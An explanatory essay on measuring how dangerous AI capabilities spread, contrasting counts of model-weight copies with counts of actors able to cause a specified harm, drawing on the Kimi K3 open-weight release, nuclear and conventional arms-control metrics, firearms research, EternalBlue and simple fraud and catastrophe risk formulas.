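# Measuring the spread of dangerous AI capabilities: counting model copies or counting holders above a capability threshold

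## Models, copies, holders and thresholds

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of some other capacity for serious harm, to more people, groups or states. Diffusion is a broader term for the spread of any technology. When the capacity comes from an artificial intelligence (AI) model, analysts can measure its spread by counting either copies of the model or the people, groups and states that can do the harm with the model's help. The two counts often differ, because a model is a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, while the skill, equipment and money needed to do harm with it may stay rare.

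Kimi K3 is a recent case of the disagreement. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, opened the model to customers of its online service on 16 July 2026. On 27 July it put the model itself on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, where developers could download, alter and host it freely, according to WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). About seven hours earlier, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the release page, showed 1,821 accounts waiting for the files. Within days, not even Moonshot could know how many copies existed. But on 23 July CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had published the results of a joint test with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found K3 well below the leading closed models in cyberattack ability.

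Measured in copies, a dangerous capability spread a long way that week, from machines under Moonshot's control to an unknown number of disks around the world. But the number of people able to do some particular harm may hardly have grown, because stronger models were already on sale and few of those who can store K3 can run it.

### Weights and access

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, and the finished numbers are the model's weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from an agency of the US Commerce Department, explains that the weights determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. One download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi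 K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). A download that size fits on an ordinary external hard disk.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells a service that lets customers send in text and get text back through a web page or programming interface. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home.

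### Five routes

Open release is the most visible way a capability spreads. There are at least four others, and they affect the two counts differently.

Theft and leaks come closest to release in their effect. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues recount in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that in February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites. They also point out that a thief can take the weights before the developer puts the model into service. A public leak may produce thousands of copies, while an intelligence service that steals the weights may make only one but be very well placed to use it.

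A developer can also imitate a model by training another one on its outputs, which is called distillation. Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way in March 2023, using sample answers from an OpenAI model to retrain LLaMA for less than $600. They did not need a copy of OpenAI's model. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, and Moonshot had not publicly responded, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weak results in cyber and mathematics, next to its strong scores on popular benchmarks, could be a sign of distillation. This evidence is weak, since uneven results can have other causes. Still, some abilities may carry over through distillation and others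 may not, which makes it difficult to treat an imitation as equal to the original.

A group can also develop a capability independently, without any contact with the original model. AlphaFold 2 is a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and about two years after its announcement an outside group had built and published a similarly capable one. Falling costs let more groups take this route. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. It also cites a 2024 estimate by Rahman and colleagues that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 took. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first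 appearance in an open-weight one, by whatever route.

The last route is paid access, which lets a customer use the model without receiving the model file. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3 (a token is a word or part of a word), according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Resellers can pass that access on to people the developer doesn't know about.

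Only release and theft put copies of the original weights in new hands. A count of one closed model's copies will therefore not change as customers, imitators and rivals gain its capability.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the routes into one formula. What matters for a given actor is the first date on which any route delivers an adequate substitute for the capability in question:

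*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, …)

If each route delivers at a constant yearly rate, independently of the others, the rates add, and the expected wait is one divided by their sum. Commey's illustrative rate for a sophisticated adversary is 0.95 a year, which gives a wait of about 1.05 years. If theft accounts for 0.30 of that rate, perfect security against theft would leave 0.65 and lengthen the wait to about 1.54 years. The rates are assumptions, and real routes are not independent (a strong open release shortens the wait for many actors at once), but the arithmetic shows why closing one route adds less delay than one might hope.

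### Why nobody can recall a release

The developer of a closed model can ban a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Hugging Face could delete a model's page, but as NTIA explains, people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users' computers supply the file to one another and no single party is in control. A model on private hardware need not contact its publisher, so the publisher cannot shut it down or correct it remotely. The person running it can also retrain it to remove the refusals its developer trained in. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse, for models with dangerous capabilities, as "persistent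 and irreversible". Releasing a newer version does not remove the old one. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, but copies of K3 that were on people's disks in July can remain there.

The model file is more permanent than people's ability to use it. NTIA treats size as an important factor in whether legal takedowns can work, because large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. K3 is a very large model, and Moonshot's guidance, which Commey cites, recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. A government that cannot find every copy might still put pressure on the facilities that can run one at full size. This pressure will become less effective as hardware gets cheaper and people make smaller derivatives.

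### Four things to count

A copy is one stored set of a model's weights, whether or not anybody runs it. A running instance uses a copy to perform a task. One stored copy can start many instances if there is enough hardware. The weights each instance loads into chip memory count as part of that instance, not as another copy. For example, The Standard reported that within 48 hours, demand for K3 had strained Moonshot's computing capacity so much that the company stopped taking new subscribers. Storing more copies of the weights would not have let it serve more customers.

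A holder is a person, group or state that can use the model, through its weights or a service. A capable holder is one that can cause a specified harm by combining the model with the complementary inputs it has (skill, materials, equipment, money and organisation).

This example uses a hypothetical open-weight model, and the harm is breaking into a defended company network and stealing its customer records. A university laboratory keeps three copies, two of them backups, and runs one instance. A hobbyist has two copies but no hardware that can run them. A cloud company stores one copy, runs eight instances and sells access to twenty customers.

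| | Copies | Running instances | Holders | Capable holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hobbyist | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Its twenty customers | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 22 | 3 |

If the hobbyist makes ten more backups, the number of copies rises to 16 and nothing else changes. If the cloud company shuts down, the number of copies falls from six to five, and the number of holders falls from 22 to one, at least until the customers find another host. If an experienced intruder joins one of the other customers, the number of capable holders rises to four, but the numbers of copies, instances and holders stay the same.

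Of the three capable holders, only one customer is above the threshold because of the model. The cloud company has security staff who could carry out such a break-in unaided, and the other customer is a criminal gang that was already doing so before the model existed. Uplift is the improvement a model makes to someone's performance over what they could do without it. Finding out what a model has changed requires comparing the number of capable holders with and without it, which is much harder than counting them once.

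Holders above a capability threshold are not necessarily hostile. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused to handle the material. The team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, as Commey describes. A count of holders able to work with live attack code would include this team.

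### Which harm, and for whom

"Dangerous capability" has a definite meaning only once the harm and the actor are specified. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a gate as the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The actor approaches the gate by climbing a ladder of expertise, money, materials and access, with some rungs in place before the model adds any. A model's explanation of uranium enrichment would bring a novice little closer to the gate, because the novice would still lack centrifuges. The same explanation might supply the missing step for a state with trained scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

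A capability threshold here means the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a given actor, but developers have not always specified both the harm and the actor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes several thresholds from an earlier Anthropic policy. The one for weapons of mass destruction specifies both: it is the ability to significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The one for cyber is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", without specifying who would be carrying them out. It is therefore unclear whether the model must enable a beginner to carry out a destructive attack or only save a professional some time, and the two readings would give very different numbers of capable holders.

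Regulators' thresholds are even further from a count of holders. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that doesn't specify a harm or an actor. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that such rules, like developers' own frameworks, specify what developers must do as capability rises but barely address who may obtain the capability afterwards.

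Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing effort that bring out what a model can do. A skilled team may get a model over a threshold that most of its holders would never reach with it, and hurried testers may miss an ability that a patient user later finds. Even with the same effort, the result can depend on which harm is tested. K3 completed one of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, but it did not gain the ability to run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks.

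### The two measures

The first measure is the number of copies of a given model, meaning every stored set of its weights on a given date, wherever it is and whoever has it. To measure the spread of a capability, one adds up the copies of every model that passes some test for that capability. The test also sets a threshold, but it applies only to the model.

For the second measure, fix a harm *h* and a date. For each holder *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the ability that *i* can bring to bear on *h*, using the best model available to it together with its complementary inputs, and let *θ* be the level at which *h* becomes feasible. The measure is

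*N*(*h*) = the number of holders for whom *A*ᵢ ≥ *θ*

The holder count counts actors rather than files. It is also imprecise, because a state with thousands of operators and a lone criminal each count as one holder, and an actor who barely clears the threshold counts as much as one far above it.

The release of K3's weights on 27 July 2026 increased the number of copies by an unknown amount. Its effect on the number of holders above the capability threshold depends on the harm. For harms that require the strongest closed models, it added few capable holders or none. The release is more worrying for attacks on small, poorly defended networks. Customers had already been able to use K3 online for eleven days, and CAISI found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such attacks. The people newly enabled by the weights were therefore mostly those who could get the model running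 somewhere but whom a provider would have refused, banned or scared off. Few could run it on their own machines, but customers of any cloud company willing to host K3 do not need their own hardware. Nobody has published an estimate of how many such people there are, and Commey lists the number of attackers enabled only by easy public release among the quantities that remain unmeasured.

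## How the spread of weapons is measured, and what carries over to AI

Arms control analysts have decades of experience in choosing between counting weapons and counting those able to use them, and in finding out later that they had drawn a line in the wrong place. Their two counts often disagree, as they do for AI models. But most of their methods assume that a weapon is a physical object that somebody has to make, which a copy of a model is not.

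### Warheads and nuclear states

Vertical proliferation is the growth of arsenals in states that already have nuclear weapons, and horizontal proliferation is their spread to new states. Since the 1980s, the number of warheads has fallen sharply while the number of nuclear-armed states has grown. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. By January 2026 they held an estimated 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Over the same period India, Pakistan and North Korea built up arsenals and South Africa gave one up, which left nine nuclear-armed states.

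Even the warhead count depends on which warheads it includes. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 9,745 warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The overall number, which includes retired warheads, is still declining, according to SIPRI's summary of *World nuclear forces* (2026), because Russia and the United States have been dismantling old warheads faster than states deploy new ones. Like a copy of a model held by someone who can't run it, a retired warhead awaiting dismantlement belongs in the inventory but is weak evidence of what its owner could do tomorrow.

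Russia and the United States together hold about 83% of the usable warheads and North Korea has perhaps 60, but a count of nuclear states gives all three the same weight. Diplomats mostly accept this because, as Hymans (2010) explains in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, getting even a small first arsenal is a revolutionary change in a state's international position. He points out that scholars intensely study why states "go nuclear" but not why they "go aircraft carrier". Counting holders therefore makes the most sense where the first weapon matters far more than the hundredth.

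### Where to draw the nuclear line

Counting nuclear states requires a rule for when a state becomes one, traditionally its first successful test explosion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 uses a version of this rule, reserving the legal status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had made and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. A test is public and hard to dispute, but a state can have a bomb without one. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and Israel, which SIPRI counts among the nine nuclear-armed states, does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

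Many analysts therefore draw the line earlier, at the point where a state has enough material for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls this amount a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for material lost in processing. The current values are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

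This threshold applies to material, and the agency assumes that a state has everything else it needs to make a bomb. The IAEA also publishes estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. Those estimates assume that the state already has the factories, has tested the processes, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. The agency's standard inspection criteria likewise do not presume that any state lacks these abilities. In the terms used for AI models, the agency counts the dangerous ingredient and assumes that every holder has all the complementary inputs. This is a sensible precaution for an inspector whose worst mistake would be to miss a bomb, but it means the count can be much higher than the number of states that could make one.

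Judging a country by its plutonium can overstate its weapons capability, as Hymans's account of North Korea shows. In November 1993, a US intelligence estimate concluded that North Korea probably already had one or two nuclear weapons, because it had enough plutonium and intended to use it. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was asked whether North Korea had turned its plutonium into weapons or only into weapon-grade fuel. He answered, "What's the difference?" North Korea's first test, two years later, released probably less than one kiloton, surely far less than the device's makers had intended. Hymans concludes that in 2006 North Korea was still "a non-nuclear weapon state in spite of itself", and that two US administrations had badly overestimated it.

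Hymans is right about 2006, but North Korea kept going and now has about 60 warheads and enough fissile material for at least 30 more. The threshold based on fissile material was wrong as a description of what the country could do in 1993, but fairly good as a warning of what it would be able to do later. A threshold based on tests can also get the timing wrong. India needed at least another year of work after its May 1998 tests before it could claim a usable force. Hymans would keep testing as the main threshold and add an analysis of which states have reasons to skip it, so that the measure considers a state's motives as well as its weapons.

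The thresholds are partly political. The US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kg of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg, because the two make different assumptions about the adversary (Moore 2025, *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*). If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. Its threshold therefore reflects what governments will pay to check as well as physics. Any official threshold for AI models will be open to the same pressure.

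### States that could build a bomb

Nuclear latency is the capacity to build nuclear weapons without having done so. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries developed this capacity between 1939 and 2012 and that only 10 of them went on to acquire arsenals. This is a strong reason not to treat the number of capable holders as a forecast of attacks.

The figure of 31 depends on a definition that includes any country with at least one plant for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from used fuel, since making the material is the most difficult step. Even laboratory-scale plants qualify, so one could reasonably leave out a country such as Yugoslavia, whose plants could produce only small amounts. Other researchers, using different thresholds, have counted anywhere from five to 69 latent states. An index that adds up indirect signs of technical ability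 can also give a high score to a country that lacks the decisive capability. One such index gave its top score for 2001 to Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela, which had research reactors but no way to make bomb material.

Latency can also decline. The number of countries operating such plants peaked at 22 in 1987, and many plants closed after the Soviet Union collapsed. A state that shuts its only enrichment plant would need years to rebuild that ability, whereas someone who deletes a model can download it again the same day.

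A yes-or-no threshold also doesn't show how close a state is to crossing it. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a dataset with three stages on the way to a weapon. A later report by PNNL, a US government laboratory, lists these as exploring, pursuing and acquiring, with "not interested" for all other states. Singh and Way then used hazard models, which estimate how various conditions change the chance that a state takes the next step at a given time. Proliferation was strongly associated with a state's wealth, the threats around it, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy. These correlations come from a small number of nuclear programmes, but several concern a state's reasons for wanting a bomb, which can't be learned from an inventory of plutonium. A graded scale for AI would likewise have to distinguish a group that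 has only downloaded a model from one that is working towards a particular harm with it.

### Missiles, tanks and rifles

Missile controls base their threshold on the harm a missile could do. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western governments set up in 1987, puts its strictest limits on systems that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. A simple nuclear warhead weighed roughly 500 kg, and 300 km was far enough to matter strategically in a small theatre of war. A missile can fly farther with a lighter load, so officials judge what it could do with different loads rather than relying on its advertised range and payload. AI evaluations face the same issue, since a developer's published score may understate what a determined user can elicit from the model.

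Governments set the missile threshold with ballistic missiles in mind, but large drones turned out to cross it too. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as belonging to the less restricted category, even if they met the range and payload criteria. A threshold based on two measurable quantities is easy to apply, but it can cover things that didn't worry the people who set it, or miss things that would have.

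The simplest way to measure the spread of conventional weapons is to count them. Since the early 1990s the United Nations has asked governments to report their yearly arms exports and imports to its Register of Conventional Arms, which counts weapons in seven categories, including battle tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Reporting is voluntary, and many governments leave gaps. The Register also ignores differences between tanks, so 100 old ones add as much to the totals as 100 new ones.

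The Stockholm institute designed its trend-indicator value to address that weakness. Each type of weapon gets a value based on its production cost, or on a comparison with similar weapons where the cost is unknown. The value is meant to reflect the military resources transferred, regardless of the price paid. A second-hand weapon counts for 40% of a new one, so 100 used tanks add as much as 40 new ones of the same type. This is a better guide than a bare count, but it still measures equipment and not the ability to use it. A modern fighter aircraft gets the same value whether or not the air force that buys it has trained pilots.

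Rifles and handguns are much harder to count. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, estimated that there were about 1.01 billion firearms in the world at the end of 2017. Civilians had about 857 million of them, armed forces about 133 million and police forces about 23 million. Official registers covered only about 100 million of the civilian guns, so the researchers estimated the rest from household surveys, expert estimates and comparisons between similar countries. Guns are still easier to count than copies of an AI model, because they have to be made in a factory or workshop and usually pass through a shop, while a model can be copied without a factory.

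### Gun ownership and gun deaths

Firearms are the closest thing to a test of whether wider possession of a weapon is associated with more harm. In a paper in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Michael Siegel, Craig Ross and Charles King compared all 50 US states from 1981 to 2010. No yearly survey of gun ownership covered every state, so they estimated ownership from the share of suicides that involved a gun, which tracks survey results closely where surveys exist. After adjusting for differences such as poverty, urbanisation and other kinds of crime, they found that each additional percentage point of gun ownership was associated with a 0.9% higher firearm homicide rate (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 1.4%). If the relationship holds over a wider range, a state with ownership ten points higher would have a rate about 9% higher.

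This doesn't prove that guns caused the extra killings. People may buy guns because homicides are rising where they live, and states differ in ways that no adjustment fully captures. State averages also can't show whether the new owners did the shooting.

The study's measure of ownership is closer to a count of holders than a count of guns. It reflects how many people live with a gun, so a collector who buys a twentieth rifle barely changes it. The difference is large in the United States, where a national survey in 2015 found that about 3% of adults owned half of the country's guns. The finding therefore supports the idea that harm rises with the number of people who have access to a weapon, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the total number of guns.

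How far the result applies to AI depends on the harm. Almost any adult can kill with a loaded handgun, so nearly every owner is a capable holder. Similarly, most people who have a model may be able to use it for fraud or for attacks on badly protected computers. But most would lack the other things needed for an attack that requires a laboratory, so the number of owners would be a much poorer guide to how many people could carry one out.

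### When numbers can replace quality

There is one setting in which the number of weapons matters more than their quality. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked it out during the First World War for battles in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Suppose one side has *A* units, each of which destroys *a* enemy units per hour, and the other has *B* units, each of which destroys *b* per hour. The losses are then

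d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Multiply the first equation by *aA* and the second by *bB*, and the right-hand sides become identical. It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant for as long as the battle lasts. If the difference is positive, the first side still has units left when the second has none. A side's fighting strength is therefore

strength = quality × number²

A force of 100 units of quality 4 has a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000. A force of 200 units of quality 1 has the same strength, 1 × 200² = 40,000, so the two fight to a draw. Doubling the number of units makes up for a fourfold gap in quality. The number is squared because a larger force does more shooting and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In this example, the smaller force destroys enemy units at twice the rate, but the larger force has twice as many units, so both shrink by the same fraction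 every hour.

The result holds only if the whole force fights at once. If the 200 weaker units arrive in two groups of 100, the stronger side has about 87 units left after beating the first group and about 71 after beating the second. Real battles fit the equations only loosely, because terrain, surprise and morale also matter and soldiers can rarely all see one another.

In a single covert attack, strength does not grow with the square of numbers, because nobody is wearing down the attacker's copies and extra copies do not draw fire away from the others. An intruder gets into a company's network by finding one way in and not being noticed. Two hundred copies of a model that cannot find the way in may all fail for the same reason, while one copy of a better model could succeed. More attempts help when each has some chance of success, but they also give the defender more chances to notice.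 Against a long list of separate targets, doubling the effort might double the number of victims, but it would not quadruple it.

Even where quantity matters, the relevant number for AI is the number of running instances. A general with 200 tanks can send them all into battle, but a person with 200 copies of Kimi K3 can't run any of them without suitable computers.

### Two weapons that people could copy

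Governments have already tried to contain dangerous information that anyone could copy. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, a strong encryption method, in 1977. The US government controlled exports of strong encryption software much as it controlled exports of weapons, because criminals and foreign governments could use it to hide their messages. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recall that the government also proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act. Protesters printed RSA source code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking.

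For the first decade or more, much of the limit on the use of encryption came from slow hardware rather than the controls. The method was public from the late 1970s, but ordinary people did not have computers fast enough to use it comfortably until the early 1990s, when cheap processors spread its use. Better hardware could likewise spread the use of very large open-weight models, which many people can store but few can run. The two cases differ in what a new user can do. Encryption mainly protects its user, works as well for a beginner as for an expert, and needs little besides a computer. The government's failure to stop it therefore turned out to be harmless or even fortunate, but we cannot assume the same of a tool for attack.

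EternalBlue is the more harmful precedent. The US National Security Agency reportedly wrote this exploit, software that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, to break into computers running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online. In May the WannaCry attack used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting hospitals across England. In June the NotPetya attack used it along with other methods, and the White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

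Both measures explain part of this. The leak turned a closely held tool into one that anybody could download, and ordinary criminals used it. But the US and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military, so the two most destructive known uses came from holders who already had skilled teams and a reason to attack. Many of the victims had not installed a fix that had been available for weeks. The number of copies stayed high afterwards, but the exploit became less useful as people updated their computers.

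The target of an attack can also copy the exploit used against it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group it called Buckeye had used versions of tools from the same American source at least a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from traffic it captured during an attack. Model weights are harder to copy this way, because the target sees only the model's actions and never receives the file. Fixing one flaw also doesn't make a model useless if it can look for others.

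### Four weapons side by side

The comparison below takes an exploit that works against a particular flaw and the weights of a large open-weight model.

| | Rifle | Nuclear warhead | Exploit | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | Hundreds of dollars or more | Very high; needs scarce material and special plants | Almost nothing | Almost nothing beyond storage |
| Does use consume it? | No, only ammunition | Yes | No, but use can expose it and fixes make it useless | No, only computing time and power |
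| Can outsiders see it? | Rarely, apart from sales records and registers | The warhead is easy to hide; plants and tests are harder | Usually not until somebody uses it | Not in storage; large computing sites are visible |
| Can anyone recall it? | Partly, through confiscation or buy-backs | Yes, if the state agrees to dismantle it | No, but users can fix the flaw | No, once the weights are public |
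| What else does the user need? | Ammunition and a little practice | A delivery system and a military organisation | An unprotected target and usually some skill | Suitable chips, plus whatever the particular harm requires |

Model weights resemble an exploit in most rows and hardly resemble a warhead. But they differ from exploits in two important ways. A model has many uses, most of them legitimate, so many more people have a reason to keep and improve it. A large model also needs far more computing hardware than an exploit does, which makes physical equipment more relevant to measuring its spread.

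### What fails for the file and holds for the hardware

Nuclear inspection relies on bookkeeping. The IAEA compares a plant's records with what its inspectors measure, which can reveal that plutonium has been removed. Copying a model file leaves the original in place, so a similar audit would find nothing missing, although a security team may catch the transfer while it is happening.

Weapons totals also depend on each unit adding capability. Sixteen kilograms of plutonium count as two significant quantities, and ten more tanks make an army stronger. A second copy of a model on the same computer adds no capability, so the unit counts of the UN Register and the Small Arms Survey have no useful equivalent for stored files. Weighting each copy by the model's quality, as the trend-indicator value does for weapons, wouldn't help, because the total would still include redundant copies.

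Latency measures count states, so they avoid the problem of identical copies, but they depend on a bottleneck. A state that cannot make or obtain bomb material cannot build the bomb, even if it has many physicists. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. They conclude that governments should put most of their effort into making society more resilient to attacks. They are persuasive that access to the model file is not a bottleneck, but their own discussion of biological attacks lists several later ones, including materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Latency measures for AI could be built around those, with a separate measure for each harm, since the measures for a bioweapon and a computer attack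 would be quite different.

Chips are much more like the things arms control was designed to count. A chip can be in only one country at a time, can do only so much work at a time, and takes a factory to replace. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, quotes an earlier paper by Sastry and colleagues that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large training sites are also hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore considers a US-Chinese agreement under which each side would declare any training run above a set amount of computing. Counting units works for hardware, and so would a weighted total that gave faster chips a higher value. Limits on chip exports rely on the same physical properties.

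A fixed line between safe and dangerous amounts does not carry over to AI, even for hardware. The IAEA's significant quantities for uranium have stayed the same since 1980 because the physics of a bomb has not changed, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the efficiency of language models doubles about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. At the central rate, a developer could reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing after about 28 months, so a threshold that was right when an agreement was signed would be ten times too high. Daley adds that developers can also give a model new abilities without another training run, by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

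Hardware is also harder to interpret than a missile silo. The same cluster may serve a hospital, a chatbot company and an intelligence agency, and an inspector who learns enough to distinguish their workloads may also learn secrets. The nuclear powers faced that problem in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, not a result from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

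Some analysts think open models have already made the nuclear approach inadequate. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that once a strong model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or check what the model is used for. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model. Their argument holds for models small enough to run on a few privately owned machines, but it is weaker for a model the size of K3, which most users can run only in a data centre.

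Counting hardware is more useful before a model exists, when it can reveal that somebody is preparing to train one. If the parties to an agreement discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the agreement gives them "information, not a warning", in Daley's words. The number of suitable chips then still limits how many instances people can run at once, but not how many copies they can store.

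## What each measure predicts about misuse

Whether counting copies or counting capable holders gives the better warning of misuse depends on what limits the particular harm. A fraudster who sends ten million messages needs computing power and very little talent, and can expect to make more money by sending twenty million. A group planning a single catastrophic attack needs abilities that few people have, and more computing power may not make up for lacking them. CSIS covers both dangers by defining a significantly dangerous capability as one that either expands who can cause a harm or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which people can cause it.

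Two short formulas make the difference precise. They are illustrations with invented numbers, not estimates of real risks.

### Fraud, where volume is the limit

For bulk fraud, the expected loss in a year is

expected loss = malicious holders × runs per holder × success rate × loss per success

A run here is one attempt on one victim. Suppose that 1,000 malicious holders each make 10,000 attempts a year, that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and that each success costs the victim $500. The expected loss is

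1,000 × 10,000 × 0.0001 × $500 = $500,000

The loss doubles to $1 million if each holder makes twice as many attempts or if there are twice as many malicious holders.

The number of running instances is a better guide to this kind of harm than the number of copies, which doesn't appear in the formula. Copies add to the loss only if they lead to more runs, and a fraudster can start many instances from one copy or buy runs from a service without having a copy. The number of copies is still a rough guide for models small enough to run on a laptop, because nearly everyone who stores such a model can also run it.

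*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same four factors to model computer attacks: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The researchers estimated a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI, then asked experts how much AI would change each factor. They call an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and an increase in the chance of success "efficacy uplift". "Target uplift" is the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims.

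Because the factors multiply, modest gains can combine into a large one. In the fraud example, a model that doubled the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per success would raise the expected loss eightfold, to $4 million, even if the number of fraudsters stayed the same. But a gang that moves from defrauding individuals to defrauding banks also needs more skill, so volume is no longer its only limit.

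The loss can't keep doubling forever. Banks add checks, and people who have received fifty fake messages stop answering them. The success rate then falls as the number of runs rises, so anyone who applies today's success rate to a much larger number of future runs will overestimate the loss.

### One catastrophic attack, where skill is the limit

For a catastrophe, what matters most is whether it happens at all. Let *N* be the number of capable holders, *m* the chance that a given one of them attempts the attack in a year, and *q* the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each holder then has a chance *mq* of causing the catastrophe that year and a chance 1 − *mq* of not causing it. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them causes it is (1 − *mq*)ᴺ, and so

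chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *mq*)ᴺ

With *m* at one in a million and *q* at 0.1, the results are:

| Capable holders (*N*) | Yearly chance of at least one success | Chance if *N* were half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 10 million | 63% | 39% |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

The chance of a catastrophe rises almost in proportion to the number of capable holders, up to about a million. Beyond ten million, it approaches certainty, and further spread mainly increases the expected number of attacks. Preventing spread is therefore most valuable early. Halving the number of capable holders from 1,000 halves the chance of a catastrophe, while halving it from 100 million hardly reduces that chance.

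Extra backups have no effect here because they don't change *N*. A billion copies held by people below the threshold also add nothing, although those people could do a great deal of damage by using the copies for fraud.

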